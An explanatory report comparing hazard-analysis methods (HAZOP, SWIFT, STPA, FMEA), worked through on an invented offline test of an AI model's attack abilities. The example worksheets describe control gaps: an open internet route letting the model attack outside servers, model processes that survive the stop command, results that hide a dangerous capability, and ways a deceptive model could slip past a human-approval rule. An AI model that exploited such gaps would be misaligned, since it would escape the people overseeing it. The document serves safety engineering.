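The chemical company ICI developed the method in the 1960s, when it was building much larger plants and having trouble running them. *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (Crawley, 2018) traces it to a study of a phenol plant in 1964 and a trial of the full method on a boiler plant in 1968. ICI already reviewed its designs, but it thought the quality of the reviews depended too heavily on who took part, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance *HAZOP* on ASEMS Online. Other chemical companies took up HAZOP after the 1974 disaster at a plant in Flixborough, England, which killed 28 people.

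### How a team works through a design

BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), the British version of an international standard, sets out the procedure. The current edition, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), mainly changes the terminology. In outline, the team does the following:

1. Divide the design into parts small enough to say clearly what each one should do.
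2. Agree on the design intent of a part, meaning what its designers want it to do.
3. Apply a guide word to that intent and decide whether the resulting deviation is credible.
4. If it is, look for its causes and its consequences.
5. Record the existing safeguards and any action needed, with the name of the person responsible.
6. Repeat with the next guide word, and then with the next part.

There are seven basic guide words.

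| Guide word | Meaning | Example from a chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing that the designers intended happens | No flow |
| More | Too much of something | Higher temperature |
| Less | Too little of something | Lower temperature |
| As well as | The intention is met, but something else happens too | Impurities |
| Part of | Only some of the intention is met | Only part of a fluid transfer takes place |
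| Reverse | The opposite happens | Liquid flows backwards |
| Other than | Something else happens instead | Transfer of the wrong material |

The guide word "as well as" deserves particular attention in a test of an AI model. It describes a case where the whole intention is achieved together with something else, according to the process-safety consultancy Primatech. An example is a test that is meant to be offline but has an open internet connection. The model can reach all its targets, so checking that the network works would not reveal the open connection.

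BSI recommends a team of at least four people and rarely more than seven. The study leader, who should not be closely associated with the project, plans the study, proposes the guide words and runs the sessions. A recorder with good technical knowledge writes down the results. A designer explains how the system would respond to each deviation, and a user explains what that would mean in practice. Specialists join for the parts they know about.

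For the offline test, the leader could come from another test team. The test designer would explain the design, the run operator would speak as its user, and an infrastructure engineer would be the specialist. De Jong would not let the designer help find hazards, but in a HAZOP the designer has to, because the team needs to know how a deviation could arise.

According to BSI, the best time for a HAZOP is just before the design is frozen, when there is enough detail to answer the questions and changes are still possible. *Improving Analysis of Hazard & Risk Identification Workshops* (Turner, 2018) describes an eight-day study of an offshore oil and gas project that took about 58 hours to cover 24 sections of the design, or nearly two and a half hours for each. The four elements of the offline test would take almost ten hours at that rate, but probably less in practice, because a section of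 an oil platform has pressures, temperatures and flows to consider separately.

### The 28 prompts for the offline test

The team begins by writing down the intent of each element:

- **Task instructions:** tell the model what to find and which machines it may attack.
- **Network connection:** lets the model reach the fictional targets and nothing else.
- **Tools and credentials:** let the model run the approved programs and log in only where the test requires it.
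- **Stop procedure:** ends a run and everything that the run has started.

Four elements and seven guide words give 28 prompts. Before the session, the leader works out what each combination could mean. BSI expects some to be meaningless, and the leader marks those with a dash. The entries are invented, as in the earlier examples.

| | Task instructions | Network connection | Tools and credentials | Stop procedure |
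|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | The run can't begin | The model can't reach any target | No tool works | The run ignores the command |
| More | – | Heavy traffic puts a target out of use | An approved key opens too much | Other runs stop too |
| Less | – | The connection is slow | Some tools are missing | – |
| As well as | The model also reads notes from another run | The internet is reachable as well as the test machines | A company key is on the machine too | The command also deletes the logs |
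| Part of | The list of permitted targets is missing | The model can't reach some targets | Some tools are broken | The model stops, but its programs keep running |
| Reverse | – | Outsiders can connect to the model's machine | – | A recovery program restarts the run |
| Other than | The model gets instructions for a different test | A target's address belongs to a real company | – | The command stops the wrong run |

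In the session, the team looks for causes and consequences and fills in a worksheet. Six of its rows might look like this:

| Prompt and deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network connection, as well as: the internet is reachable as well as the test machines | A firewall rule for software updates lets other traffic through | The model attacks an outside company's server | The firewall blocks most addresses | Infrastructure team tries to reach an outside address before each run |
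| Network connection, reverse: outsiders can connect to the model's machine | A maintenance login is open to the internet | Somebody steals the attack programs | Password | Infrastructure team closes the login |
| Network connection, less: the connection is slow | Many runs share it | The run takes longer | – | None |
| Task instructions, part of: the list of permitted targets is missing | A script cuts off long instructions | The model attacks machines it should leave alone | Firewall | Run operator checks the text that the model received |
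| Tools and credentials, part of: some tools are broken | An update removed a program they need | The company releases a dangerous model because it scored badly | None | Test designer tries every tool by hand |
| Stop procedure, part of: the model stops, but its programs keep running | The command closes only the model's own session | An attack continues with nobody watching | None | Infrastructure team makes the command switch off the whole machine |

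Of the 28 prompts, six are meaningless and three lead only to inconvenience (a run that can't begin, a slow connection, and other runs stopping too). The other 19 lead to nine hazards. Five of the 19 are ways the test could make a dangerous model look harmless, and four are ways a run could continue after the stop command.

"Reverse" shows why a team should hesitate before leaving out a guide word. BSI's examples describe it as normally not relevant to programmable electronic systems, but for the offline test it revealed the open maintenance login, which no other prompt had brought up.

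### What the structure guarantees

Unlike an open question or a brainstorm, a completed HAZOP guarantees that someone has applied every guide word to every listed part. An auditor can check this if the recorder wrote down every result, including those where the team found no problem.

But the guarantee covers only what appears in the description of the design. The offline-test team would miss three hazards or causes from the earlier exercises:

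- The infrastructure engineer noticed that the hidden text might be readable without breaking into anything. The fictional targets are not one of the four elements, so the team never examines them.
- The security office had muted the alarms from the test machines. It isn't in the design at all.
- A run could go on for days. None of the seven guide words concerns time. BSI offers four more that do (early, late, before and after), but using them all would raise the number of prompts from 28 to 44.

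Even a correct diagram can leave out a detail that matters. Crawley describes a refrigeration plant whose oil drain had a spring-loaded valve to keep air out. The spring was stronger than the process pressure, so the oil couldn't drain. The symbol on the diagram didn't show what kind of valve it was, and the HAZOP missed the problem. Similarly, a box labelled "firewall" on a network diagram doesn't show the firewall's rules.

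A team can also consider the right prompt and still miss the hazard. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, credit HAZOP with covering deviations very completely, but say that whether it covers hazards equally completely depends on the skill of the leader and the team. Primatech, summarising a critique of the method, lists a lack of guidance on finding the causes of deviations among its weaknesses. ICI wanted a technique that depended less on who took part, and HAZOP seems to have achieved this for the questions a team considers, but much less for the answers it gives.

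In the offline-test grid, for example, the leader put a dash under "task instructions, reverse" because instructions pass from the test designer to the model. But if the instruction file is on the model's machine, the model may be able to edit it. An auditor would see that the team had dealt with all 28 prompts and would have no reason to recheck that one.

Repetition gives some protection, because several prompts often lead to the same hazard. In a simple model suggested by Crawley, if a team has a chance F of missing a hazard at one prompt, its chance of missing it at two is F². If F is 30%, the chance falls to 9% with two prompts and to less than 1% with four. This is too optimistic, because the chances aren't independent. If nobody in the room knows about the firewall rule for updates, the team will miss it as a cause every time. Repetition helps most with hazards that someone knows about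 but doesn't think of at first. It also makes the sessions tedious, which Rushton and colleagues warn can reduce people's interest in suggesting causes.

ASEMS Online calls HAZOP effective for both technical faults and human errors, but Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, count human error and organisational failure among its weaknesses. How well HAZOP deals with human error probably depends largely on what the team treats as a part. Rausand (2005), in *HAZOP*, describes a version for procedures, in which the parts are the steps that people carry out. Crawley reports that one such study unexpectedly found that the written procedure itself was dangerous.

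This version would help with the offline test. The team could add a fifth element, the check before each run, with the intent that the infrastructure team confirms the model's machine can't reach the internet. Applying the guide word "no" then gives "nobody checks the connection". The team would naturally ask why, and could find the cause that came up in the pre-mortem, which is that the test designer and the infrastructure team each leave the check to the other.

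### Does HAZOP suit AI?

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered using HAZOP to study how an AI company could lose control of a coding agent that it uses internally. They decided against it because it assumes well-defined parts with a clear design intent and doesn't account for adversaries. They also wanted to find hazards that emerge from interactions between parts, which STPA's developers say their method covers.

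They are right about the model itself, because nobody can write down the intended flow of a model's reasoning as an engineer can for the flow through a pipe. Without a definite intention to compare against, the guide word "other than" is hard to apply. HAZOP also has difficulty with adversaries, since a team considers one deviation at a time. A model trying to complete its task could combine an update server that forwards traffic with a password left in a file, although neither looks serious alone. Process engineers have a similar problem with combined failures, and BSI advises them to add other techniques, such as fault trees.

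However, much of what surrounds a model has a clear intent. A test environment should have no internet connection, a permission should cover certain files, and a release procedure should require certain approvals. Carlucci and colleagues' scenario includes a rule that a person must usually approve any command outside a permitted list. A HAZOP team could easily list deviations from that rule, such as nobody approving the command, the reviewer seeing only part of it, or something other than the approved command running. This might show what a deceptive model could do without being caught or stopped, though not whether the model is deceptive.

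Researchers have also tried to extend HAZOP to machine learning itself. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) analyses an underwater vehicle that uses a neural network to find its dock. It divides the analysis into three levels: the whole vehicle, the development of the network, and the network's internal layers. At the development level, the guide words apply to steps such as collecting and labelling data, so "less", for example, means less data instead of less water.

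Qi and colleagues deal with adversaries by adding "attack" as a deviation and listing known kinds under it, such as poisoned training data. That makes "attack" more like a category heading than a guide word, and it will mostly remind people of attacks they already know about. Qi and colleagues illustrate their own method with a single case, the vehicle, which shows that the adaptation is possible but not that it finds more hazards than an ordinary HAZOP.

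Work on language models and agents is at an earlier stage. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) includes HAZOP in a catalogue of strategies for systems built on large language models. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose a 90-minute sweep that applies adapted guide words to an AI coding agent. The sweep is one of several tests of whether the person who approves a system understands it well enough, and they had not yet tried any of the tests. A team with 28 prompts would have about three minutes for each, enough to spot an obvious gap but not to trace many causes.

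Anyone who adapts the guide words also has to decide which ones to use. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) points out that there is no systematic way to choose them for a new field, so the result depends on the expertise of whoever does the choosing. The number of prompts also grows quickly. For a first attempt on an AI test, it seems sensible to keep the seven standard words, add "late", and put the effort into describing the design properly.

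### How a HAZOP turns into form-filling

By the 1980s, according to Crawley, many leaders had little training and recited one combination after another. They applied every guide word even where it meant nothing, and teams became so used to this that they objected when a leader left one out for a good reason. Crawley recommends asking about real events. A leader can ask what would happen if a particular pump stopped, and then what else could stop the flow, instead of saying "no flow". For the offline test, a leader could replace "stop procedure, no" with "It's three in the morning, you press stop and the model carries on. What has happened?"

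Teams also think less clearly when they are tired. Crawley has seen mental fatigue set in within five minutes and advises ending the session when it does, even halfway through a part. Rausand recommends sessions of no more than two hours. In Turner's eight-day study, the average session lasted more than three and a half hours.

Turner's survey of senior safety engineers confirmed that sessions usually speed up as a study goes on. Turner proposes recording the time and value of each row. A new, fully developed hazard scores 1, a partly copied entry 0.5, and a cross-reference or a finding of "no hazard" 0.1. Rows that lead to recommendations score more. A leader who notices a sudden run of copied rows could then call a break. The score would be harmful as a target for the team, though, because people could raise it by inventing recommendations, and an honest "no hazard" would barely raise it.

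Writing an entry for every prompt can encourage form-filling. Recording only the problems is quicker but leaves no evidence that the team considered the other prompts. Only a minority of the ten offshore operators that Rushton and colleagues surveyed made an entry for every guide word. For a test with 28 prompts, a full record is probably worth the extra time.

A language model could now fill in all 28 rows before the team has met, but Barrett and colleagues warn that AI-generated documents can look coherent without anyone understanding the system they describe. Pasman and Rogers report that only about 10–30% of the scenarios identified by one earlier program for automating HAZOP were judged correct and useful. Today's models may do much better, but the team should still complete its own worksheet before looking at one written by a model.

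The last way to waste a HAZOP is to leave its actions undone. Crawley says that some companies treat the study as a necessary evil and then overlook the actions. If the worksheet assigns the infrastructure team to close the login, somebody has to check that it is closed before the first run.

### SWIFT, the quicker variant

SWIFT, the structured what-if technique, takes less time than HAZOP because the team examines whole stages of an operation instead of applying every guide word to every part. The leader prepares a short list of headings, such as people, timing, equipment and information. The team goes over how a stage should work, then suggests questions that begin with "What if" or "How could". For each question, the team discusses causes, consequences and safeguards and agrees on actions, much as in HAZOP.

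For the start of a run in the offline test, the questions might include:

- What if the run starts before anyone has checked the connection?
- What if the run operator's shift ends and nobody takes over?
- How could the model get an old version of the instructions?

The question about the shift probably wouldn't come up in the 28-prompt HAZOP, because the run operator isn't one of the four elements. But SWIFT doesn't require the team to ask whether outsiders can connect to the model's machine. It relies more than HAZOP on people thinking of the right question, and if they skip a subject, there is no blank row to show that they missed it.

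IEC says that what-if analysis can be used early, when little is known about a system, or later, if a less detailed analysis is enough. A developer could therefore use SWIFT while the offline test is only roughly planned, then use HAZOP on the network connection and the stop procedure once the infrastructure team has configured them.

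## STPA, which examines commands, feedback and authority

A HAZOP team looks for departures from the design intent, so it can overlook a hazard in a system that works as its designers intended. In 2012 a Tupolev aircraft landed in Moscow in a crosswind, with a softer touchdown than usual. The switches that detect weight on the wheels didn't activate, so the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the runway, stayed closed, as they should in flight. The pilots assumed the reversers would open as always and applied high engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment.

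Leveson and Thomas use this case to introduce the idea behind STPA (system-theoretic process analysis). Nothing had to break for the accident to happen. The software had wrongly registered the aircraft as in flight, and the pilots wrongly believed the reversers were opening. Both responded as they should have if those things had been true.

### Safety as a control problem

In STPA, a controller is a person, team or program that gives commands. It uses feedback about whatever it controls to update its picture of the situation, which Leveson and Thomas call the process model. This model consists of beliefs for a person and data for a program. The controller chooses commands using a rule, such as a checklist or an algorithm. If its process model is wrong, it can cause an accident even when it follows a good rule.

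A controller's picture of the system is often wrong because feedback is missing. The pedals in a flight simulator at the University of Graz kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator didn't reproduce this movement, so pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. An FMEA team might have listed "pedal breaks" and recommended stronger pedals. Leveson and Thomas consider it better to change the software so that pilots feel the dip.

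Google had a more damaging accident of this kind in 2021. *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, a 2024 article by Google engineers published by the computing association USENIX, describes it (SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running). One of Google's programs cuts a service's quota of computing resources if the service consistently uses less than its quota. The program received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low, so it calculated a smaller quota, as designed. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it never notified anyone. The cut then caused a significant outage.

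Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes what seems to be the same outage. There were signs of the coming change for 30 days, but no engineer was monitoring them. Google could have prevented the outage at any point during that time, which is why STPA analysts focus on hazardous conditions rather than on the event that causes the damage.

De Jong's brainstorming groups also found hazards in which nothing fails, but a brainstorming group has to think of such hazards, while STPA gives the analyst a diagram in which to look for them.

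### The four steps

1. **Losses and hazards.** The people with a stake in the system name the losses they want to prevent. The analysts draw the system's boundary, list the hazards that could lead to each loss, and turn each hazard into a constraint. For example, "the model can reach outside computers" becomes "the model must not be able to reach outside computers".
2. **Control structure.** The analysts draw each controller above whatever it controls, with commands as downward arrows and feedback as upward arrows.
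3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, they ask when it would lead to a hazard if nobody gave it, if somebody gave it, if it came at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasted too long or stopped too soon.
4. **Loss scenarios.** They work out why a controller would act unsafely, and why a safe command might not have its intended effect.

The arrows in the diagram represent information, not cables, and an arrow showing a command doesn't mean that the command will be obeyed. To decide which feedback a controller needs, the analysts list its responsibilities, then what it has to know to fulfil them, and then how it could find that out.

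An entry in the third step names the controller, the command, how it is unsafe, the circumstances and the resulting hazard. The circumstances have to be the actual conditions, not what the controller believes them to be. "The operator starts the run while the network is open" is correct, but "the operator starts the run in the belief that the network is closed" includes a cause, which belongs in the fourth step.

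Leveson and Thomas say that the four ways for a command to be unsafe are provably complete. However, analysts still have to imagine the circumstances in which a command is unsafe, such as a soft landing in a crosswind, and they may miss some.

### Twelve cells for the offline test

For the offline test, assume that the company wants to prevent two losses: damage to an outside organisation, and the release of a dangerous model that looked harmless in the test. The analysts list three hazards, invented like the rest of the example:

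- **H1:** The model can send commands to computers outside the test environment.
- **H2:** A run continues when it should have ended.
- **H3:** The results understate what the model can do.

H1 and H2 can lead to the first loss, and H3 to the second. The analysts then draw a small control structure with three commands. In table form, it looks like this:

| Command | Who gives it | What they need to know | Feedback they get |
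|---|---|---|---|
| Set the network rules | Infrastructure team | Which computers the model's machine can reach | A list of the rules in force |
| Start the run | Run operator | Whether the network is closed and the targets work | A message that the machines are on |
| Halt the run | Run operator | What the model is doing, and whether everything has stopped | A log of the model's session |

Every row already has a gap between the last two columns. A list of rules doesn't show what the machine can actually reach, a machine can be on while its network is open, and a session's log can't show programs that keep running after the session ends.

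Three commands and four ways to be unsafe give 12 cells:

| Command | Not given | Given wrongly | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the network rules | The team sets no rules for a machine that joins the environment late (H1) | The team allows traffic to an update server that forwards it to the internet (H1) | The team closes the connection after the run has started (H1) | An opening for maintenance stays in force during the next run (H1) |
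| Start the run | The operator skips a run that tests one of the model's main skills (H3) | The operator starts the run while the network is open (H1) | The operator starts the run before the targets work (H3) | – |
| Halt the run | The operator doesn't halt a run in which the model is attacking a stranger's server (H2) | The operator halts a run in which nothing is wrong (H3) | The operator halts the run hours after the model began attacking a stranger's server (H2) | – |

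Two cells are blank because the start and halt commands have no duration. Four of the ten entries concern timing, which the seven basic HAZOP guide words don't cover. A cell can hold several entries, so a full analysis would be longer than this table.

### From one cell to its causes

Take the cell in which the operator starts the run while the network is open. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons why a controller might act unsafely. One of them, a physical failure of the controller, applies to machines rather than to a person. The analysts can ask about the other three:

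- **Is the operator's rule for starting a run inadequate?** The checklist has no step for testing the connection.
- **Did another controller give the operator an unsafe command?** The test designer, who is behind schedule, has told the operator to start tonight.
- **Does the operator have a wrong picture of the system?** The operator believes the network is closed because the task instructions say so.

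The analysts then ask why nothing corrected the operator's belief. The only feedback the operator gets before a run is a message that the machines are on, and nothing reports the state of the network. When the analysts ask who should have arranged such a report, they find that the test designer and the infrastructure team each expected the other to check the connection, and that nobody has made either responsible for it.

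The HAZOP worksheet already assigned the check to the infrastructure team, but that doesn't help if the operator never gets the result. The STPA analysts would therefore require that the infrastructure team be responsible for the check, that its result reach the operator, and that the start command not work without a recent successful check.

Authority matters as well as information. An operator who knows that the network is open may still start the run if only the test designer can postpone it. Carlucci and colleagues used a method related to STPA to examine AI companies' public documents, and found no one named as having the authority to pause or restrict an AI system's internal use. The companies may have given someone that authority without saying so publicly.

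The 12 cells don't cover safe commands that fail to take effect. Suppose the operator orders the run halted at the right moment, but the command closes the model's session and leaves an attack program running. Analysts would find this problem only in the fourth step, when they ask how a correct command could fail. A team that runs out of time after filling in the table would miss it.

### What the analysts still have to choose

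The first step of STPA, a method known for being systematic, is almost as open-ended as asking "What could go wrong?", because somebody has to decide which losses matter. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing the stakeholders, such as users, producers, customers and operators, and asking what each one values. A team that listed only those four for the offline test would leave out the stranger whose server the model attacks, although Leveson and Thomas's sample losses do include damage to outside objects.

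The HAZOP team found that outsiders could use an open maintenance login to steal the attack programs. Theft isn't one of the two losses above, so the STPA analysts have no reason to look for it. They might still find it if someone writes "the infrastructure team allows incoming connections" and can't link the entry to any hazard, because Leveson and Thomas advise then checking whether a hazard is missing. This safeguard works only if someone writes the entry down instead of dismissing it as irrelevant.

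STPA is therefore better at expanding a list of concerns than at supplying one. For example, in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) began the analysis of an AI research agent with hazards from a threat model that Mylius assumed somebody had already developed. For the offline test, it makes sense to run the open question, the brainstorm and the pre-mortem first, then take STPA's losses and hazards from their results.

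Analysts also choose where to draw the system's boundary. Leveson and Thomas recommend including the parts over which the designers have some control. If the analysts include the security office, they will probably draw an arrow for its alarms and discover that someone has muted them. Otherwise they will miss this, as the HAZOP did.

A narrow boundary saves time, however. In *STPA Guide*, written for the Finnish research centre VTT, Berger (2024) warns that even a small system can require an extensive analysis. He suggests ways to limit the work, such as excluding maintenance and restarts or studying them separately. In the offline test, excluding maintenance without studying it separately would leave the analysis without the temporary opening that stays in force during the next run.

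The analysts also have to decide whether the model is a controller. The control structure above treats it only as part of the run that the operator controls. Another analyst might draw the model as a controller that commands its tools, and add a row for "attack a target". One entry would be that the model attacks a real company's server. The model's picture of the situation is wrong because its instructions say there is no internet connection, and the analyst would ask what feedback could correct that picture. Both diagrams are legitimate, but only the second leads to a requirement about what the model should do when a target looks real.

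### How much analysts agree

Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to produce different control structures and hazards from the same sources. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which they say let others inspect an analyst's judgements but don't eliminate them. Leveson and Thomas add that a mistake about who controls whom usually has little effect on the results. An analyst who draws a command as feedback won't examine it in the third step, but should reach the same scenarios in the fourth, which covers missing and late feedback. That seems right for a mislabelled arrow, but the fourth step wouldn't help with a controller that nobody drew.

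In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*, outside researchers Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) tested STPA and two other systems-thinking methods. They measured reliability by whether the same analyst identified the same risks when repeating an analysis, and validity by how well the risks matched an external standard. Analysts identified the most risks with STPA, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no statistically significant differences between them. If one person's two analyses can differ this much, a single STPA is a poor basis for concluding that a hazard doesn't exist.

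A shared model of control may still help people agree. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme and Stanton had 30 expert analysts use CAST, a method related to STPA for investigating accidents, and two other methods. Agreement was again weak to moderate, but significantly higher between analysts who used CAST. The analysts were explaining past accidents, though, which gave them more common ground than people have when they imagine future ones.

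In another comparison, *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and Hulme), STPA came closest overall to a benchmark among four methods. But each method had a single analyst, so the result could reflect the analyst's skill as much as the method.

One remedy is to have two people draw the control structure separately before anyone fills in the table. If the infrastructure team and the test designer each show the other checking the network, they have found within an hour a responsibility that neither has taken on.

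### What STPA costs

The best-known figures on STPA come from a reliability pilot at Google, which Falzone and Thomas described in 2021. According to Mylius, two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and identified defects behind at least four major incidents. If each spent half their time on it, the pilot took about five person-months, which is worthwhile if it prevents even one major outage.

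The claim that doing the pilot's analysis earlier "would likely have prevented" four incidents is less certain, because the incidents had already happened. To prevent them, the engineers would have had to find the same defects without hindsight, and their colleagues would have had to fix them in time.

Google has since reported that STPA requires less effort. The USENIX article says an analysis takes "engineer-weeks", and that Google has found hundreds of scenarios this way in some of its most complex systems, with a wide range of impacts. The article doesn't say how many were serious or what the same engineers could have found in the same time by another method. Google has also had to modify STPA, and its podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* discusses how to make the pure method more practical and efficient for commercial software.

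These figures probably leave out much of the effort of learning STPA. Holthaus, a technical writer at Google, reports that a two-day workshop wasn't enough to teach people to draw useful control structures. Choosing the right level of detail was especially hard. Each of the seven participants had also brought a different system, and the instructors struggled to understand these systems. Google later offered a three-day workshop on the whole method. Only about half of those who had registered for the first one came, and most attendees didn't go on to try STPA on their own systems.

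*Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit of a talented team that had spent several years applying STPA to an important government information system without producing what its sponsor wanted. The auditors compared the team's work with an industry standard for STPA. Of 70 items, the team had fully addressed none, mostly addressed one, partly addressed ten and not addressed 57 at all; the other two didn't apply. The team had used STPA's vocabulary but skipped most of its activities.

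Thomas and Young blame the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training and a plan for the analysis. The standard appeared only in March 2025, so the team may have done much of its work before then. They contrast this with a US Air Force team that had training and a facilitator and took one or two weeks to apply STPA before the flight test of an aircraft flown by AI.

An AI company that wants to use STPA should therefore budget for someone who has done it before. Berger recommends that an STPA practitioner lead the team and do the writing, that the team include at least one expert on the system, and that it meet face to face for the first two steps. If a test starts in two days, it may be worth drawing just the control structure. Holthaus describes a Google diagram with only four boxes that immediately showed that one controller lacked the feedback it needed to make its decisions.

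### Who supplies the evidence

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA has found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They developed STPA and teach it, so they have a stake in that conclusion. Trials comparing STPA with FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP have had more mixed results.

Thomas is also an author of much of the other favourable evidence, including the audit, the report on Google's pilot and the most prominent evaluation by aviation regulators. In that evaluation, *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), experts from American, European and Brazilian regulators, the UN's aviation agency and NASA learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already passed standard safety assessments. They found real flaws that the earlier teams had overlooked, and recommended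 that modern safety assessments include STPA.

An important strength of the design was that participants compared their findings with actual safety problems they hadn't known about beforehand. But others had already analysed the systems, and a second look with any method might have found something new. To separate the effect of the method from the effect of a second look, another team would have had to repeat the standard assessment. Van Houdt, the other author, was one of the project's sponsors.

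Thomas and Young attribute the project's poor results to incorrect use of STPA, and the audit scores support them. But if people explain every disappointing STPA result this way, no result can count against the method. A method that skilled engineers can misapply for years without noticing also has a practical weakness, even if it works well when experts use it.

Google isn't fully independent of STPA's developers either. Two of its employees taught the method alongside Thomas at a workshop in March 2026 (slides by Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026, *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*). Still, Google pays for the engineers' time and has kept using STPA since 2021, which is better evidence of the method's value than an endorsement. However, a company that tried STPA and gave it up would have had little reason to publish an article about it.

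## Comparisons in other industries

Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA finds all the causes that older methods find, and many more. Testing this claim requires asking which methods find more hazards and which find different ones. These are separate questions because a list of 70 hazards may still lack most of the entries on a list of 60. Researchers in healthcare, transport and port automation have examined both, mostly in small studies.

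### Which methods find more hazards

The most detailed comparison is *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014). It covers a London service in which pharmacists manage patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Patients have a blood test every six to eight weeks, and the pharmacist then sets their dose. Two groups examined the service in separate workshops on the same day, one using SWIFT and the other using HFMEA, the healthcare version of FMEA. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrative assistant and a software developer, none of whom had used such a method before. The same two facilitators led both workshops, and both groups worked from a diagram that divided the service into seven steps, from obtaining the list of patients to concluding the appointment.

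The SWIFT group identified 61 risks in two hours, and the HFMEA group identified 72 in six hours, including half an hour for lunch. Excluding lunch, that is about 30 risks an hour for SWIFT and 13 for HFMEA. The comparison is a little unfair to HFMEA, because its group also rated each risk and decided which ones needed further analysis. But a team with six hours could hold a second and third SWIFT session, and the study can't show whether those would add more than 11 risks.

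The SWIFT group may have run short of time. It listed 16 risks for the first step, twice as many as the HFMEA group, but only 5 for the last, compared with the HFMEA group's 12. Nine of the ten participants said they had needed more time.

Potts and colleagues conclude, partly from participants' feedback, that SWIFT seems less effective than HFMEA. They write that only HFMEA participants thought their workshop had identified new hazards. But the paper's questionnaire results show that all five SWIFT participants thought so, as did four of the five HFMEA participants. The groups did differ on whether the workshop had changed their understanding of the risks in their work, with four HFMEA participants saying it had, but only one SWIFT participant.

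STPA had an advantage over FMEA in a better-balanced trial. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The groups analysed a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision-avoidance system. Each group used fault trees on one system, FMEA on another and STPA on the third, so no technique had the benefit of the best group or the easiest system. Students had two hours of training before each analysis and two hours to complete it. The researchers counted software safety requirements, which are rules the software must follow to avoid a hazard.

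| Average result | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of all types of requirement | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

STPA took 23% longer than FMEA, but its share of the requirements was 36% larger, so the extra time probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The differences in share were statistically significant, although each technique had only three analyses.

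Both measures may mislead. The shares in the first row add up to 100%, so either no two techniques ever led to the same requirement or, as seems much more likely, the researchers counted duplicates more than once. In that case, a requirement that all three groups found counts three times, and the row shows how much each group wrote. For the second row, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner sorted the requirements into types partly by using Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA. Fault trees were also at a disadvantage, because an analyst who draws one starts from an unwanted event that somebody has already named.

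*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) reports 22 hazards from STPA and 21 from FMEA for a car system that warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver doesn't react. A single analyst applied each method, with no time limit, and they estimated afterwards that the two methods had taken about the same time.

The equal totals don't show that the methods are equally good. The analyst who used FMEA had 20 years of industry experience, while the one who used STPA had five years in safety research, and that gap could have hidden an advantage for STPA. Of the 21 Stuttgart students, 16 had no background in safety analysis and the other five had learned about fault trees or FMEA in their studies, so that trial is better evidence about what beginners can do in an afternoon. For an AI team with two hours before a test, the clinic's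 figures are a reason to choose SWIFT over a rushed HFMEA.

### Which methods find different hazards

Two of the researchers independently matched entries on the clinic's two lists to compare their content. Their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They then added a category for partial matches and settled the remaining disagreements by discussion. For example, "unaware of patient transport needs" on the SWIFT list partly matched a broader HFMEA entry about patients' special requirements.

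| List | Full match on the other list | Partial match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT, 61 risks | 17 | 11 | 33 |
| HFMEA, 72 risks | 16 | 14 | 42 |

More than half of the entries on each list had no counterpart on the other. The HFMEA group gave 12 risks its highest rating and marked them for further analysis. The SWIFT list partly matched five of these and omitted the other seven, including recording the wrong dose.

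Agreement varied greatly from step to step. For the blood test, each group listed five risks, and four on each list matched. For scheduling appointments, the groups listed 5 and 13 risks, and none fully matched. It may be easier to agree on what can go wrong with a short measurement than with an administrative process that involves several people.

The facilitators led the HFMEA session after hearing the SWIFT group's answers. They tried not to let this affect them, but anything they carried over would probably have made the lists overlap more than they otherwise would have.

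The analyses of the car system had more in common. Sulaman and colleagues count 13 shared hazards out of 30 distinct ones, but in their detailed comparison, 13 FMEA entries matched only 11 STPA entries, because two STPA entries were broad enough to match two FMEA entries each. Half of the STPA list therefore had no match in the FMEA.

Only the STPA list included a false signal that makes the car brake for no reason. An analyst who asks when giving a command would be dangerous is likely to think of this. Only the FMEA list included an attacker posing as a measuring device and a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking. Neither list included human error, perhaps because the driver does little in this system.

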